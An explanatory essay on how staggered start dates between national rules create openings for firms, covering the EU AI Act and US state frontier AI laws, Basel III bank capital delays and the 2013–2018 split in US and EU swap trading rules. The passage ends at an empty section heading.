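# Gaps in timing between national rules, and the openings they leave for risky AI releases

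## What a timing gap between national rules is and when it pays to use one

A timing gap is a period in which a rule binds an activity in one jurisdiction but not yet in another. Such gaps are common because even governments that agree on what to regulate pass their laws in different years, give firms different periods to prepare, and staff their inspection agencies at different speeds. During the gap, a firm may be able to do in one place what it can no longer do in another. Banks, swap dealers, online platforms and drug makers have all operated during such gaps.

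Rules for artificial intelligence now have timing gaps too. Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. The European Union's AI Act uses a wider term, general-purpose AI model, for a model that can perform many tasks and that developers can build into many products. According to a summary by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, the EU and the states of California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that place safety duties on frontier developers. These duties are aimed at dangers such as help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and loss of human control, and they start on different dates between August 2025 and January 2028.

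### How a rule comes to bind

A law passes through several stages before anyone can be penalized for breaking it. A legislature adopts it, and some weeks later it enters into force, meaning that it legally exists. For EU regulations, this is usually the twentieth day after publication, according to *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?*, an official note on an aviation rule from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The law's duties become mandatory only on the application date, which may be much later. Sometimes there is an even later enforcement date, from which an authority can investigate and fine.

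The AI Act shows how far apart these dates can be. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines under those duties only on 2 August 2026, two years after the law entered into force (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

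Recognition by other countries comes last, and many rules never receive it. A regulator may accept another country's tests or certificates, or judge that country's rules to be as good as its own. Until it does, a firm that has satisfied one regulator has to start again with the next.

A gap can open at any of these points. One country adopts a law and its neighbour does not, or two countries adopt the same law but one allows an extra year before the duties apply. Gaps can also open when the application date is the same everywhere. The European Commission warns in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement will depend on member states designating their national authorities and giving them enough resources, so the same article may be enforced in one member state before another. A gap in recognition has a different effect from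 the rest, because it holds back products that have already passed a review somewhere.

### Late rules, weaker rules and unenforced rules

A late rule, a weaker rule and an unenforced rule call for different remedies, though people often describe any difference between countries as a gap for firms to exploit. Asking what would make the difference disappear helps tell the three cases apart.

A gap caused by a late rule closes when that rule takes effect. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which METR describes as quite similar apart from requiring faster incident reports and more detailed safety frameworks, takes effect on 1 January 2027. For most purposes, the gap between the two states therefore lasts one year.

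A gap that exists because one country's rule is weaker has no set end date. Houston, Lin and Ma (2011), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked bank lending from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. Money tended to flow from countries with stricter capital rules and more restrictions on banks' activities to countries with lighter regulation. Banks headquartered in strict countries were also more likely to open branches and subsidiaries in lightly regulated ones. Because these regulatory differences were ongoing, the study is good evidence that firms respond to lighter rules, but only indirect evidence of how they respond to a lighter rule that will last eighteen months.

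A rule changes little until somebody brings a case under it. In *The World Price of Insider Trading*, Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002) found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had insider trading laws, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. The cost of equity, the return investors demand for holding a country's shares, did not change when a country introduced its law but fell after the first prosecution.

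In *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (2009), the same two economists reported that in emerging markets, though not in developed countries, the cost of equity rose when a country banned insider trading and did not enforce the ban. Their explanation applies when a law is meant to solve a prisoner's dilemma and some people obey it even when nobody checks. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone does better if all obey, but each does better still by cheating alone. Those who obey an unenforced law give up the protection that cheating gave them, while the cheats cheat even more than before. The argument does not cover every law, and the paper excludes pollution because polluting does not protect a firm from other people's smoke. But it suggests a reason for concern about a long interval between a law's application and its enforcement, because a scrupulous firm bears the cost of complying during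 that interval and a less scrupulous rival can put it off.

### What a rule attaches to

Whether a firm can escape a rule by moving depends on the rule's trigger, the fact about the firm or its conduct that brings it under the law. The trigger may be where the firm is based, where it sells the product, or where the activity happens. The legal scholar Joanne Scott, in *The new EU "extraterritoriality"* (2014), counts conduct, nationality and presence as the established triggers of EU law, and describes newer ones that reach conduct abroad.

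If a rule applies to a firm because of where it is based, the firm can avoid the rule by moving. Kazaa's founders started the music-sharing service in the Netherlands and, after litigation there, sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that had no copyright law, while its users stayed where they were. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, cites the sale as a case of "jurisdictional exit".

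If a rule applies according to where an activity takes place, a firm can keep its headquarters and customers and move only the regulated step, which for AI might be training a model or running it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI at the point of use, makes the general point that a national regulator has direct authority only over developers, deployers and users inside its territory, so a determined actor can move the computation elsewhere instead of complying.

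A company cannot relocate to avoid a rule that applies to sales, because its customers stay where they are. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on this kind of rule. Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. For AI systems, it also covers deployers located in the EU, and foreign providers and deployers whose system's output is used there. South Korea's AI Framework Act similarly covers activities abroad that affect the domestic market or users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025).

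A rule triggered by selling in a country still leaves firms ways to avoid it. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, argue that firms could distance a system from the EU market, or add a token human decision-maker so that it arguably falls outside the legal definition of an AI system. They call this "avoision", an older term for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Such a rule also binds a firm in each country only from that country's start date, so the firm can still choose which markets to enter first.

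### Four ways to use a gap

The firm can relocate, as Kazaa did, or it can launch first where no rule yet applies and enter the regulated market later or not at all. Launching elsewhere first is usually cheaper than relocating, and it works even against a sales hook.

It can also rush a product out before the cut-off to benefit from grandfathering, the practice of exempting products already on the market, for a time or for good, when a new rule begins. The AI Act offers several such exemptions. Under *Article 111*, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Another exemption covers "high-risk" AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as biometrics or safety components. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bases this exemption on the date when the first unit of a given type and model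 reached the EU market. The provider may then keep selling further units without new duties or certificates unless the design changes significantly. One early sale can therefore protect a whole product line, and the provider has some reason to leave the design alone, even where a redesign would make the product safer.

Finally, the firm can lobby the early country to wait for the late one. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with minimal oversight, and that even modest compliance requirements could harm American national security by slowing progress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects such statements, disputes the premise that foreign competitors are unconstrained. China's mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months.

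Rules can be postponed for reasons other than lobbying. The 2026 amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the other. According to its preamble, this was because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay still gave extra time to firms that had wanted it.

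Only some of this is regulatory arbitrage, which here means moving or restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it. Relocating is the clearest case, and choosing the launch market is a milder one. Rushing and lobbying don't count, because they exploit the timing of rules without moving anything. Others use the term more loosely. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) defines arbitrage by the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment, which includes relabelling a product within a single country. *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Murray, 2026) traces the term to discussions of offshore finance in the deregulation era and finds little agreement on its scope.

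### When a gap pays

The tax scholar Victor Fleischer, whom Pollman quotes, holds that such planning is "perfectly rational" as long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. For a timing gap the savings stop on a known date, and a penalty may follow. A simple test takes in both. The firm gains from the gap if

g × T > C + p × F

where g is the monthly gain from operating under the lighter regime, T the length of the window in months, C the one-off cost of moving, p the chance of a later penalty and F the size of that penalty.

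Take some invented figures: g = 2 million, C = 20 million, p = 0.25 and F = 40 million, in any currency.

| Window (T) | Chance of penalty (p) | Gain (g × T) | Cost (C + p × F) | Does the gap pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.25 | 36 million | 30 million | Yes |
| 12 months | 0.25 | 24 million | 30 million | No |
| 18 months | 0.5 | 36 million | 40 million | No |

With the first set of figures, the firm breaks even if the window lasts 15 months. If the window lasts 18 months, the firm stops gaining once the chance of a penalty passes 0.4. If the firm doesn't need to move and only launches first in the country whose rule takes effect later, C falls to almost nothing and the break-even window drops to five months. Short gaps should therefore lead to early launches much more often than relocations.

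The test leaves out discounting and attitudes to risk, and it treats T as known, though it often isn't. For example, the EU postponed its high-risk duties by 16 months for one group of systems and 12 months for the other, and the postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties were due to apply.

C is harder to estimate than it looks. Pollman points out that laws come bundled with other things a firm wants, such as skilled staff, investors and a good name, and a firm that moves to avoid one law may lose these too. This probably partly explains why Houston and colleagues found that lighter regulation drew much more bank money when the receiving country also had strong property rights and creditor rights.

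Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act may cost up to €400,000 for some systems, against fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm that broke the law to save €400,000 would lose on average if the chance of a €35 million fine were much above 1%. This is a strong argument against evasion, but it applies only weakly to using a timing gap, because conduct in the gap is lawful where it takes place. The chance of a penalty then depends on other things, such as a look-back clause that extends the new rule to products released before it began, or older laws of general application. The penalty also need not be a fine. London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence in 2017, partly because of software the company had used to evade regulators in other cities.

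The inequality leaves out harm to other people, so it predicts which gaps firms will use but not how much harm using them will do. A firm can profit greatly from a window that does no damage, or modestly from one that causes the public a large loss.

### The case for leaving some gaps open

Some gaps are useful because a late country can watch an early one and correct its mistakes. The Commission defends the AI Act's staggered dates on similar grounds, saying they let it build on experience with the first rules, although in that case one regulator is learning from itself. Illinois is a closer example. It built on California's earlier law, passing a similar one that shortened the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028.

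Arbitrage may also let firms escape a bad rule. Houston and colleagues acknowledge that competition between regulators may make capital markets more efficient by letting banks avoid costly rules, though they worry more about the reckless lending it may permit. Pollman cites the legal scholar Kristelia García's view that arbitrage may prompt technical innovation or alert a legislature that its laws treat similar firms unequally.

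The strength of this defence depends on the rule's purpose. If a badly drafted rule mostly protects incumbents, a firm that avoids it helps customers. If the rule guards against harm that crosses borders, the people who benefit from the gap and the people exposed to the risk may live in different countries, which gives the country that has yet to adopt the rule less reason to hurry.

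## Bank capital: one Basel standard, many starting dates

Since the 1980s, bank supervisors have tried to get many countries to apply the same rule from the same date, working through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee is a forum of central banks and supervisors from 27 jurisdictions. Central bank governors set it up in 1974, after the collapse of the German bank Herstatt harmed its trading partners abroad. Its best-known standards govern capital, the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses.

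The Basel Committee (2025) notes that its decisions have "no legal force", and it relies on its members to keep their commitments. A Basel standard binds a bank only once the bank's own country has written it into its rules. In the EU, this usually takes a regulation passed jointly by the Parliament and the member states. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies must propose a rule, take comments and adopt it. The starting date in a Basel text is therefore a target that each member can miss.

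A bank's capital is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. A bank that funds 100 of loans with 92 of deposits and 8 of capital can lose 8 before its depositors are in danger. Shareholders generally expect a higher return than depositors, so banks treat capital as expensive. A country that requires less of it gives its banks a cost advantage over foreign rivals.

### The joint proposal of 1987

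This cost advantage led to the first Basel accord. In the 1980s American banks complained that they were competing with Japanese banks that held much less capital, and in 1983 Congress told US regulators to press other countries for higher standards. Talks in the Committee moved slowly, and in January 1987 the US agencies and the Bank of England went ahead with a joint proposal for measuring capital against risk. Foreign banks needed access to New York and London, so their regulators had good reason to join in. Japan joined within the year, the Committee published a common draft in December 1987, and its members adopted the accord in July 1988. It set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets and gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach that level.

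Scholars disagree about the motive for the Basel standard. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma*, describes regulators who wanted safer banks but feared that acting alone would make those banks less competitive. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American politicians wanted to shift the cost of tighter rules onto foreign banks, especially Japanese ones. In both accounts, two governments with large financial markets agreed first and the rest followed.

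### How the output floor works

A bank must hold capital equal to a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, which it calculates by multiplying each loan by a risk weight and adding up the results. A well-secured mortgage has a lower weight than an unsecured business loan. The two main ways to set the weights are the standardised approach, in which the rulebook lists them, and the internal models approach, in which a bank, with its supervisor's permission, estimates them from its own data.

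Banks' own models can measure risk more finely, but they also let a bank lower its own capital requirement. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, describe a Basel Committee exercise in which 32 large banking groups from 13 jurisdictions assessed the same hypothetical loans. Against a benchmark capital ratio of 10%, 22 of the 32 would have stayed within one percentage point, while outliers could have moved by as much as two points in either direction. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank reviewed banks' models, made over 5,000 findings and added about €275 billion to risk-weighted assets, but large differences remained.

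The output floor limits how far models can lower the total. A bank must use whichever is higher, the figure from its approved methods or 72.5% of the figure from the standardised approach:

risk-weighted assets = max(own figure, 72.5% × standardised figure)

In the Committee's example, which Arnal and Lannoo reproduce, a bank's approved methods give risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standardised approach gives 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, so the bank must use 101.5. At a requirement of 8%, its required capital rises from 6.08 to 8.12.

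The Committee phases the floor in over five years, and the EU does the same two years later. The table applies both timetables to this bank.

| Year | Floor, Basel timetable | Capital needed | Floor, EU timetable | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 55% | 6.16 | none | 6.08 |
| 2025 | 60% | 6.72 | 50% | 6.08 |
| 2026 | 65% | 7.28 | 55% | 6.16 |
| 2027 | 70% | 7.84 | 60% | 6.72 |
| 2028 | 72.5% | 8.12 | 65% | 7.28 |
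| 2029 | 72.5% | 8.12 | 70% | 7.84 |
| 2030 | 72.5% | 8.12 | 72.5% | 8.12 |

In 2026 and 2027, the EU bank needs 1.12 (about 15%) less capital than the Basel timetable would require. The difference disappears in 2030 if the EU keeps to its schedule. This is purely a timing gap, because both columns end at the same rule. Real EU banks get some further relief. For example, certain loans to companies without a credit rating keep a lower risk weight until the end of 2032, and the EU may extend such arrangements by up to four years.

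### Who started on time

The floor belongs to the final part of Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The Committee agreed on most of this part in December 2017 and finished the rules on market risk, the risk of losses on trading positions, in January 2019. It first set a start date of 1 January 2022. In March 2020, during the pandemic, the governors who oversee the Committee moved the date to 1 January 2023.

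Few members met it. Nearly three years later, at the end of September 2025, the rules on credit risk, operational risk and the output floor were in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions, and the market risk rules in nearly 40%. More than 40% of members had brought the final standards into effect in the previous twelve months. In March 2026 the governors who oversee the Basel Committee reported that about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding reforms or would do so shortly (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026). The September figures count each standard separately, while the March figure seems to cover the reforms as a whole, so they don't show a decline.

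These percentages also give every member equal weight. The United States counts as one jurisdiction in 27, although it has eight of the banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system. As of early December 2026, it had no final rule.

| | Most of the package | Market risk | Output floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel timetable | January 2023 | January 2023 | 72.5% from 2028 |
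| Canada | 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Held at 67.5% since February 2025 |
| EU | January 2025 | January 2027, with three years of relief | 72.5% from 2030 |
| UK | January 2027 | January 2027, internal models planned for 2028 | 72.5% from 2030 |
| United States | No start date | No start date | Not in the 2026 proposal |

### How one delay led to others

The delays stemmed mainly from the United States. In July 2023 the US agencies proposed a version of the rules that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16% in aggregate, starting on 1 July 2025. Banks campaigned hard against it. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a softer version with a 9% increase for the largest banks. The agencies never issued it, and after the change of administration in January 2025 nobody abroad knew when an American rule would come or what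 it would contain.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, had planned to apply the Basel standard from 1 January 2025. It moved the date to 1 July 2025, the start date in the American proposal, and then to January 2026. In January 2025 it moved the date again, to 1 January 2027, citing competitiveness, growth and uncertainty about American timing.

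Canada started early and chose a faster timetable than Basel's. Its floor was 67.5% in 2024 and was due to reach 72.5% in 2026. In February 2025 its supervisor halted further increases indefinitely and promised banks at least two years' notice before resuming them. At that level, the floor is still stricter than the EU's 55% in 2026 and falls behind the Basel timetable only in 2027.

The EU began applying most of the package in January 2025 but delayed the market risk rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. The Commission postponed them to January 2026, then to January 2027. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential* (2025) attributes the second postponement to further delays in "some major global jurisdictions". The law allowed no third postponement, so in June 2026 the Commission used another power to soften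 the rules for three years from the day they start. CDE Almería's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III market risk rules*, a notice from a European documentation centre in Spain, describes a multiplier that temporarily offsets the extra capital for banks that would need more. The rules will therefore start in January 2027, but much of their effect on capital will be held back for the first three years.

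US agencies released their new proposal on 19 March 2026. For the largest banks, it would replace two sets of capital calculations with one covering credit, operational and market risk (Federal Reserve, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). The agencies expected requirements to fall modestly for large banks and moderately for smaller ones (Federal Reserve, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026). The Fed's board approved the package by six votes to one, with Barr voting against (National Mortgage News, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*).

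The US Basel III proposal contained no deadline, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) warned in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that banks' risk teams would struggle to get money for preparation without one. Banking and housing groups asked for a start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, 2026, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*). On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, told Congress that she expected the Fed to finalise the rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters).

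### Late, or simply different?

By 2026 the United States differed from the others on the content of the rules as well as their timing, because the American proposal has no general output floor. US negotiators had insisted in 2017 that any bank using its own models should face one, according to *Europe's next chore*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. Critics therefore accuse the US of dropping a safeguard it had pressed on others.

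The criticism is partly unfair, because the proposal also removes most of the models that the floor was meant to restrain. Large US banks would use weights set by regulators for credit risk, and Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, argued that this leads to higher capital charges than their international peers face. Arnal and Lannoo largely accept the point about design. They add that existing American rules for the biggest banks were probably already stricter than the EU's, but caution that the European Central Bank estimate behind this comparison comes with little detail about its data and methods.

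Their concern is trading, where the American proposal keeps internal models. In some cases a bank could, with permission, use the standardised figure when it is lower than the model's figure. The standardised figure would then cap the requirement, although Basel meant it as a floor. This could give a bank with a large trading business a real advantage. Unlike the EU's two-year lag on the output floor, this difference has no end date.

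European banks responded quickly to the proposal. Within a day, Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reported calls in Europe for similar changes to the trading rules. In July 2026 the Commission also promised proposals to reform the output floor. Asked whether this might damage Europe's standing, the financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, replied, "It's not Europe is doing something and everybody else is faithfully implementing Basel", according to Bloomberg's *Europe rethinks capital rules after US retreat* (2026). She also played down the prospect of scrapping the floor.

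There is a reasonable case for delaying a rule when a rival does. A large company that wants to trade currencies or bonds can choose between an American and a European dealer. If only the European dealer needs more capital for the trade, the business may go to the American one, leaving the same risk backed by less capital. The EU would then have lost business by applying the rule on time, without making anyone safer.

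The case is much weaker for ordinary lending. A small firm in Spain can't easily borrow from a bank in Ohio, so a European bank faces less risk of losing that loan to an American rival. Arnal and Lannoo also find no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending by euro area banks. They recommend narrow, temporary relief for trading and no change to the floor, arguing that the EU gives up its leverage over other countries if it abandons the standard as soon as one of them diverges. Their evidence supports this division better than the broader relief banks have asked for.

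The average changes in capital requirements are small. A monitoring report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, estimated that the full package would raise minimum capital requirements by 1.0% for large European banks and lower them by 1.7% for those in the Americas. *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025* (Mok, 2026) reported that, for the world's most systemically important banks as a group, the estimated increase in requirements for Tier 1 capital, the most loss-absorbing kind, had risen to 1.8% by the second half of 2025. The rules hit some banks harder than these averages show, and those banks have the strongest reason to lobby. Even so, three years or more is a long delay for changes of this size.

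### Did banks move their business?

Governments made most of the moves described here. Economists have separately studied whether banks also shift business towards lighter rules, using data from before the final Basel package. One example is the study of lending flows by Houston and colleagues, described in the previous section.

Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, looked at takeovers instead of loans, comparing 916 cross-border deals between 1995 and 2012 with 7,297 domestic ones. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter bank regulation than their targets' home countries, which fits the idea that banks use acquisitions to move into countries with lighter rules. But when the buyer came from a stricter country, share prices rose more on the announcement of the deal, both for the target and for the two banks combined. Karolyi and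 Taboada read this as a mostly benign form of arbitrage, in which well-regulated buyers improve the banks they acquire.

Share prices are an imperfect test of that reading because they reflect gains to shareholders, who would also gain if a merged bank took more risk and left taxpayers with part of the losses. The study makes the destructive interpretation less likely but does not rule it out.

Two other studies are closer to the problem of timing because they follow what happens after one country changes its rules. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Action*, studied macroprudential measures, which aim to protect the financial system as a whole. After a country raised its macroprudential capital requirements, its companies and households borrowed more from foreign banks. Their foreign borrowing did not increase after a country tightened lending standards, for instance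 by limiting the size of mortgages relative to house prices. The paper's explanation is that lending standards usually apply to every lender in the country, including the local branches of foreign banks, while the home country sets capital requirements for those branches.

Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied the UK between 1998 and 2007, when regulators set different capital requirements for individual banks. When requirements rose, the banks under British rules cut their lending. Foreign banks' branches in the UK, which were outside those rules, lent more and made up for about a third of the cut.

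Most of this research, including the work of Houston and colleagues, measures differences in strictness. None of it isolates a case where the same rule took effect in two countries on different dates. The British study comes closest, and it suggests that lending can shift to unaffected competitors without any bank relocating.

That pattern also makes sense for the final Basel package. Regulators apply capital rules to a whole banking group, including its foreign subsidiaries, and the EU applies the floor to individual subsidiaries as well. A French bank therefore gains little by booking a trade in New York, because the trade still counts toward the group's capital requirement. It would have to move its headquarters to escape the rules, and by the break-even test, a gap of a few years would seldom cover the cost. But the gap does let an American bank offer the same trade more cheaply. The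 French bank's best response is to lobby its own government for a delay, as happened in Europe.

### Reciprocity: applying another country's requirement

Basel III addresses this problem directly in its countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital, normally between 0 and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, that a national authority can require when credit is growing dangerously fast. The buffer would leak badly if it bound only local banks, as in the British study, so the Committee added reciprocity. When a bank lends abroad, its home authority applies the buffer requirement set by the authority in the place where it lends.

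Suppose a company in country B wants to borrow 100 million, at a risk weight of 100%. The ordinary capital requirement is 8% and B has set its buffer at 2%, so a local bank needs 10 million of capital for the loan. A bank from country A, where the buffer is zero, would need only 8 million if it followed its home rules alone. If capital costs 6 percentage points a year more than debt, the bank from A saves 120,000 a year, or 0.12% of the loan. On a large corporate loan, that may be enough to win the customer.

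With reciprocity, A's regulator makes its bank hold the buffer for the places where it lends. The bank's overall buffer is an average of the national buffers, weighted by the share of its lending in each country. If the bank has 1,000 million of risk-weighted loans to companies and households and this loan is the only one in B, its buffer is

10% × 2% + 90% × 0% = 0.2%

This comes to 2 million on its 1,000 million of loans. The foreign bank now needs 10 million for the loan, the same as the local bank, so it no longer has an advantage. Booking the loan through an office in a third country would not help, because the buffer depends on where the borrower is.

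Reciprocity also aligns the starting dates. A country normally announces an increase in its buffer up to twelve months ahead, and foreign regulators are supposed to apply it to their own banks from the same day. Cuts take effect at once. Above 2.5%, however, foreign regulators may choose whether to follow.

Equal treatment on each loan doesn't remove every spillover, because a bank has a limited amount of capital to spread across countries. A bank with 20 million of capital can lend 100 million in country A and 100 million in country B if each requires 10%. If B raises its requirement to 12% and the bank keeps lending the same amount there, it needs 12 million for B and has 8 million left for A. Its lending in A falls to 80 million, although A's regulator has changed nothing. The bank could instead cut its lending in B and keep lending the same amount in A. Bahaj and Malherbe, in *The Cross-Border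 Effects of Bank Capital Regulation*, model regulators in this position and show that reciprocity still leaves them competing for scarce bank capital.

Reciprocity covers the buffer but not the rules behind the chain of delay. The Committee's members never agreed to apply one another's output floors or trading rules. If they had, the Federal Reserve would have had to enforce the EU's floor on American banks whenever they lent to European companies, which is much more to ask than adding 2% to a single loan.

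### The dashboard and the peer assessments

For everything else, the Committee relies on publicity. The Basel Committee's implementation page describes the two main parts of its monitoring programme. The first is a public dashboard that colour-codes each member's progress on each standard and links to the domestic rules. In the second, reviewers compare a member's rules with the Basel text and publish a report that grades the member on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. Between 2012 and 2016, the Committee reviewed every member's version of the earlier Basel III capital rules.

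The published grades had little force when a large member disliked them. In December 2014 reviewers judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" overall, the second-lowest grade. One reason was an exemption for many derivatives that banks trade with clients such as industrial companies, which lets banks skip the capital charge for the risk that a client's credit weakens. The EU kept the exemption when it adopted its final Basel III law in 2024. The American proposal of March 2026 would also exempt derivatives with clients from this charge, in the largest member that lacked such an exemption.

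The record on timing is mixed. The dashboard makes delays visible to everyone, including ministers and banks. Over 40% of members brought the final standards into effect in the year to September 2025, and peer pressure may have contributed, although many of those members had set their dates long before. But governments can also see exactly who else is late, and several used others' delays to justify their own.

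The Committee could only repeat its position. On 9 March 2026 its overseeing governors again called for full and consistent implementation "as soon as possible". Ten days later the United States published its proposal, without a floor or a date. Bowman rejected "blind adherence" to Basel and said that, if the Committee demanded it, she would question whether the US should take part.

Peer review of the final package will also come late. The Committee began assessing members' new risk-weight and leverage rules in 2025, on a timetable that runs to 2030. It has scheduled reports on both the EU and the United States for the second quarter of 2027 and the second quarter of 2029. The 2029 reports would appear more than six years after the rules were due.

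## Swap trading: American rules in 2013, European rules in 2018

Swap trading isolates the effect of timing better than the research on bank capital, which compares strict countries with lenient ones. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that standard derivatives should trade on exchanges or electronic platforms. The United States applied this rule between October 2013 and February 2014, and the EU followed on 3 January 2018. In between, the same large banks traded the same contracts from New York and London, but only the American side had the new rule.

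### What a swap is and what the platforms changed

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. In an interest rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a sum that neither hands over. Suppose a company has borrowed €100 million at a floating rate and fears that rates will rise. It agrees with a bank to pay a fixed 2% a year for five years and receive the floating rate. If the floating rate goes to 3%, the bank pays the company €1 million a year. If it falls to 1%, the company pays the bank €1 million a year. Either way, the company pays a net 2% a year on its loan.

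The bank, known as a dealer, makes its money from a small margin in the price. If it charges 2.01% instead of 2%, the company pays an extra €10,000 a year, or €50,000 over the life of the swap. Before the reforms, the company had difficulty telling whether 2.01% was a good price, because it had to approach dealers one by one to compare them. After the trade, the dealer offset its risk by trading with other dealers in a separate market that clients did not enter.

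The American reform created swap execution facilities, trading platforms that must run an order book where any participant can post a price. They can also send a client's request for a quote to several dealers at the same time, and the dealers bid without seeing each other's prices. The request had to go to at least two dealers at first, and to at least three from October 2014. The platforms must also give all eligible traders impartial access, which makes it harder for established dealers to keep newcomers out.

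### Why the rule followed the American party

Two offices anywhere in the world can agree on a swap, so a rule that covered only trades made in the United States would have been easy to avoid. Levinson (2015), in *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, describes the two failures behind the decision to cover trades made abroad as well. The London office of the insurer AIG made the trades that led to a $182 billion bailout by US taxpayers. Long-Term Capital Management, a Connecticut hedge fund, collapsed in 1998 with $1.2 trillion of swaps booked to a post office box in the Cayman Islands. Gary Gensler had dealt with that collapse at the US Treasury, and from 2009 he chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the agency that regulates most American swap trading.

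Gensler's staff drafted a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 that applies the swap rules to foreign activity with a "direct and significant connection" to American commerce. The CFTC then applied the trading duty to "US persons", which include American firms, their foreign branches and any foreign affiliate whose debts an American parent guarantees. If either party to a listed swap was a US person, the trade had to go through a registered platform.

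This gave foreign dealers a reason to avoid Americans. A German bank could trade with a French bank as before, but its trades with a New York bank fell under the American rule. Platforms open to US persons had to register from 2 October 2013, and many outside the United States chose not to. Trading on registered platforms became compulsory for the first group of swaps on 15 February 2014.

### The euro market splits

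The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, tracked the effect using records from LCH, a London clearing house that stands between the two parties to a trade and handles most cleared interest rate swaps. The table, from ISDA's *Cross-Border Fragmentation of Global Interest Rate Derivatives* (2016), covers European dealers' trades in euro swaps with other dealers. A small remainder of these trades was with Canadian and Asian dealers.

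| Counterparty | Sept 2013 | Oct 2013 | Aug 2014 | Dec 2014 | Dec 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another European dealer | 70.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 84.5% | 91.2% |
| A US dealer | 28.7% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 14.0% | 7.6% |

Most of the change happened in a single month. Measuring from September 2013 slightly exaggerates the jump, because the European share had averaged about 74% over the first nine months of that year. On a wider measure that also counts trades between two American dealers, trades between European dealers averaged 65.6% of the market before the rules, according to ISDA's 2015 edition of the study. By December 2015 the figure was 90.7%. Total monthly volume was only 6.9% lower after the rules, so most of the trading moved rather than stopped.

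The split opened when the platforms had to register, four months before trading on them became compulsory. Dealers were therefore reacting to the platforms' conditions of access as well as to the trading requirement.

European dealers' share of US dealers' business in dollar swaps hardly changed, falling from 51.2% in September 2013 to 47.3% in December 2015. So many participants in the dollar swap market are American that a dealer who refused to trade with them would have had few partners left, whereas a dealer in euro swaps could find nearly all the partners it needed in Europe.

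The break-even test in the first section helps explain why trades moved so quickly. The large dealers already had desks in both cities, so moving a trade cost them very little. Trading from London was lawful, so they faced little risk of a penalty. With the European rule years away, even a small monthly gain was enough to justify the move.

### Trades that moved on paper

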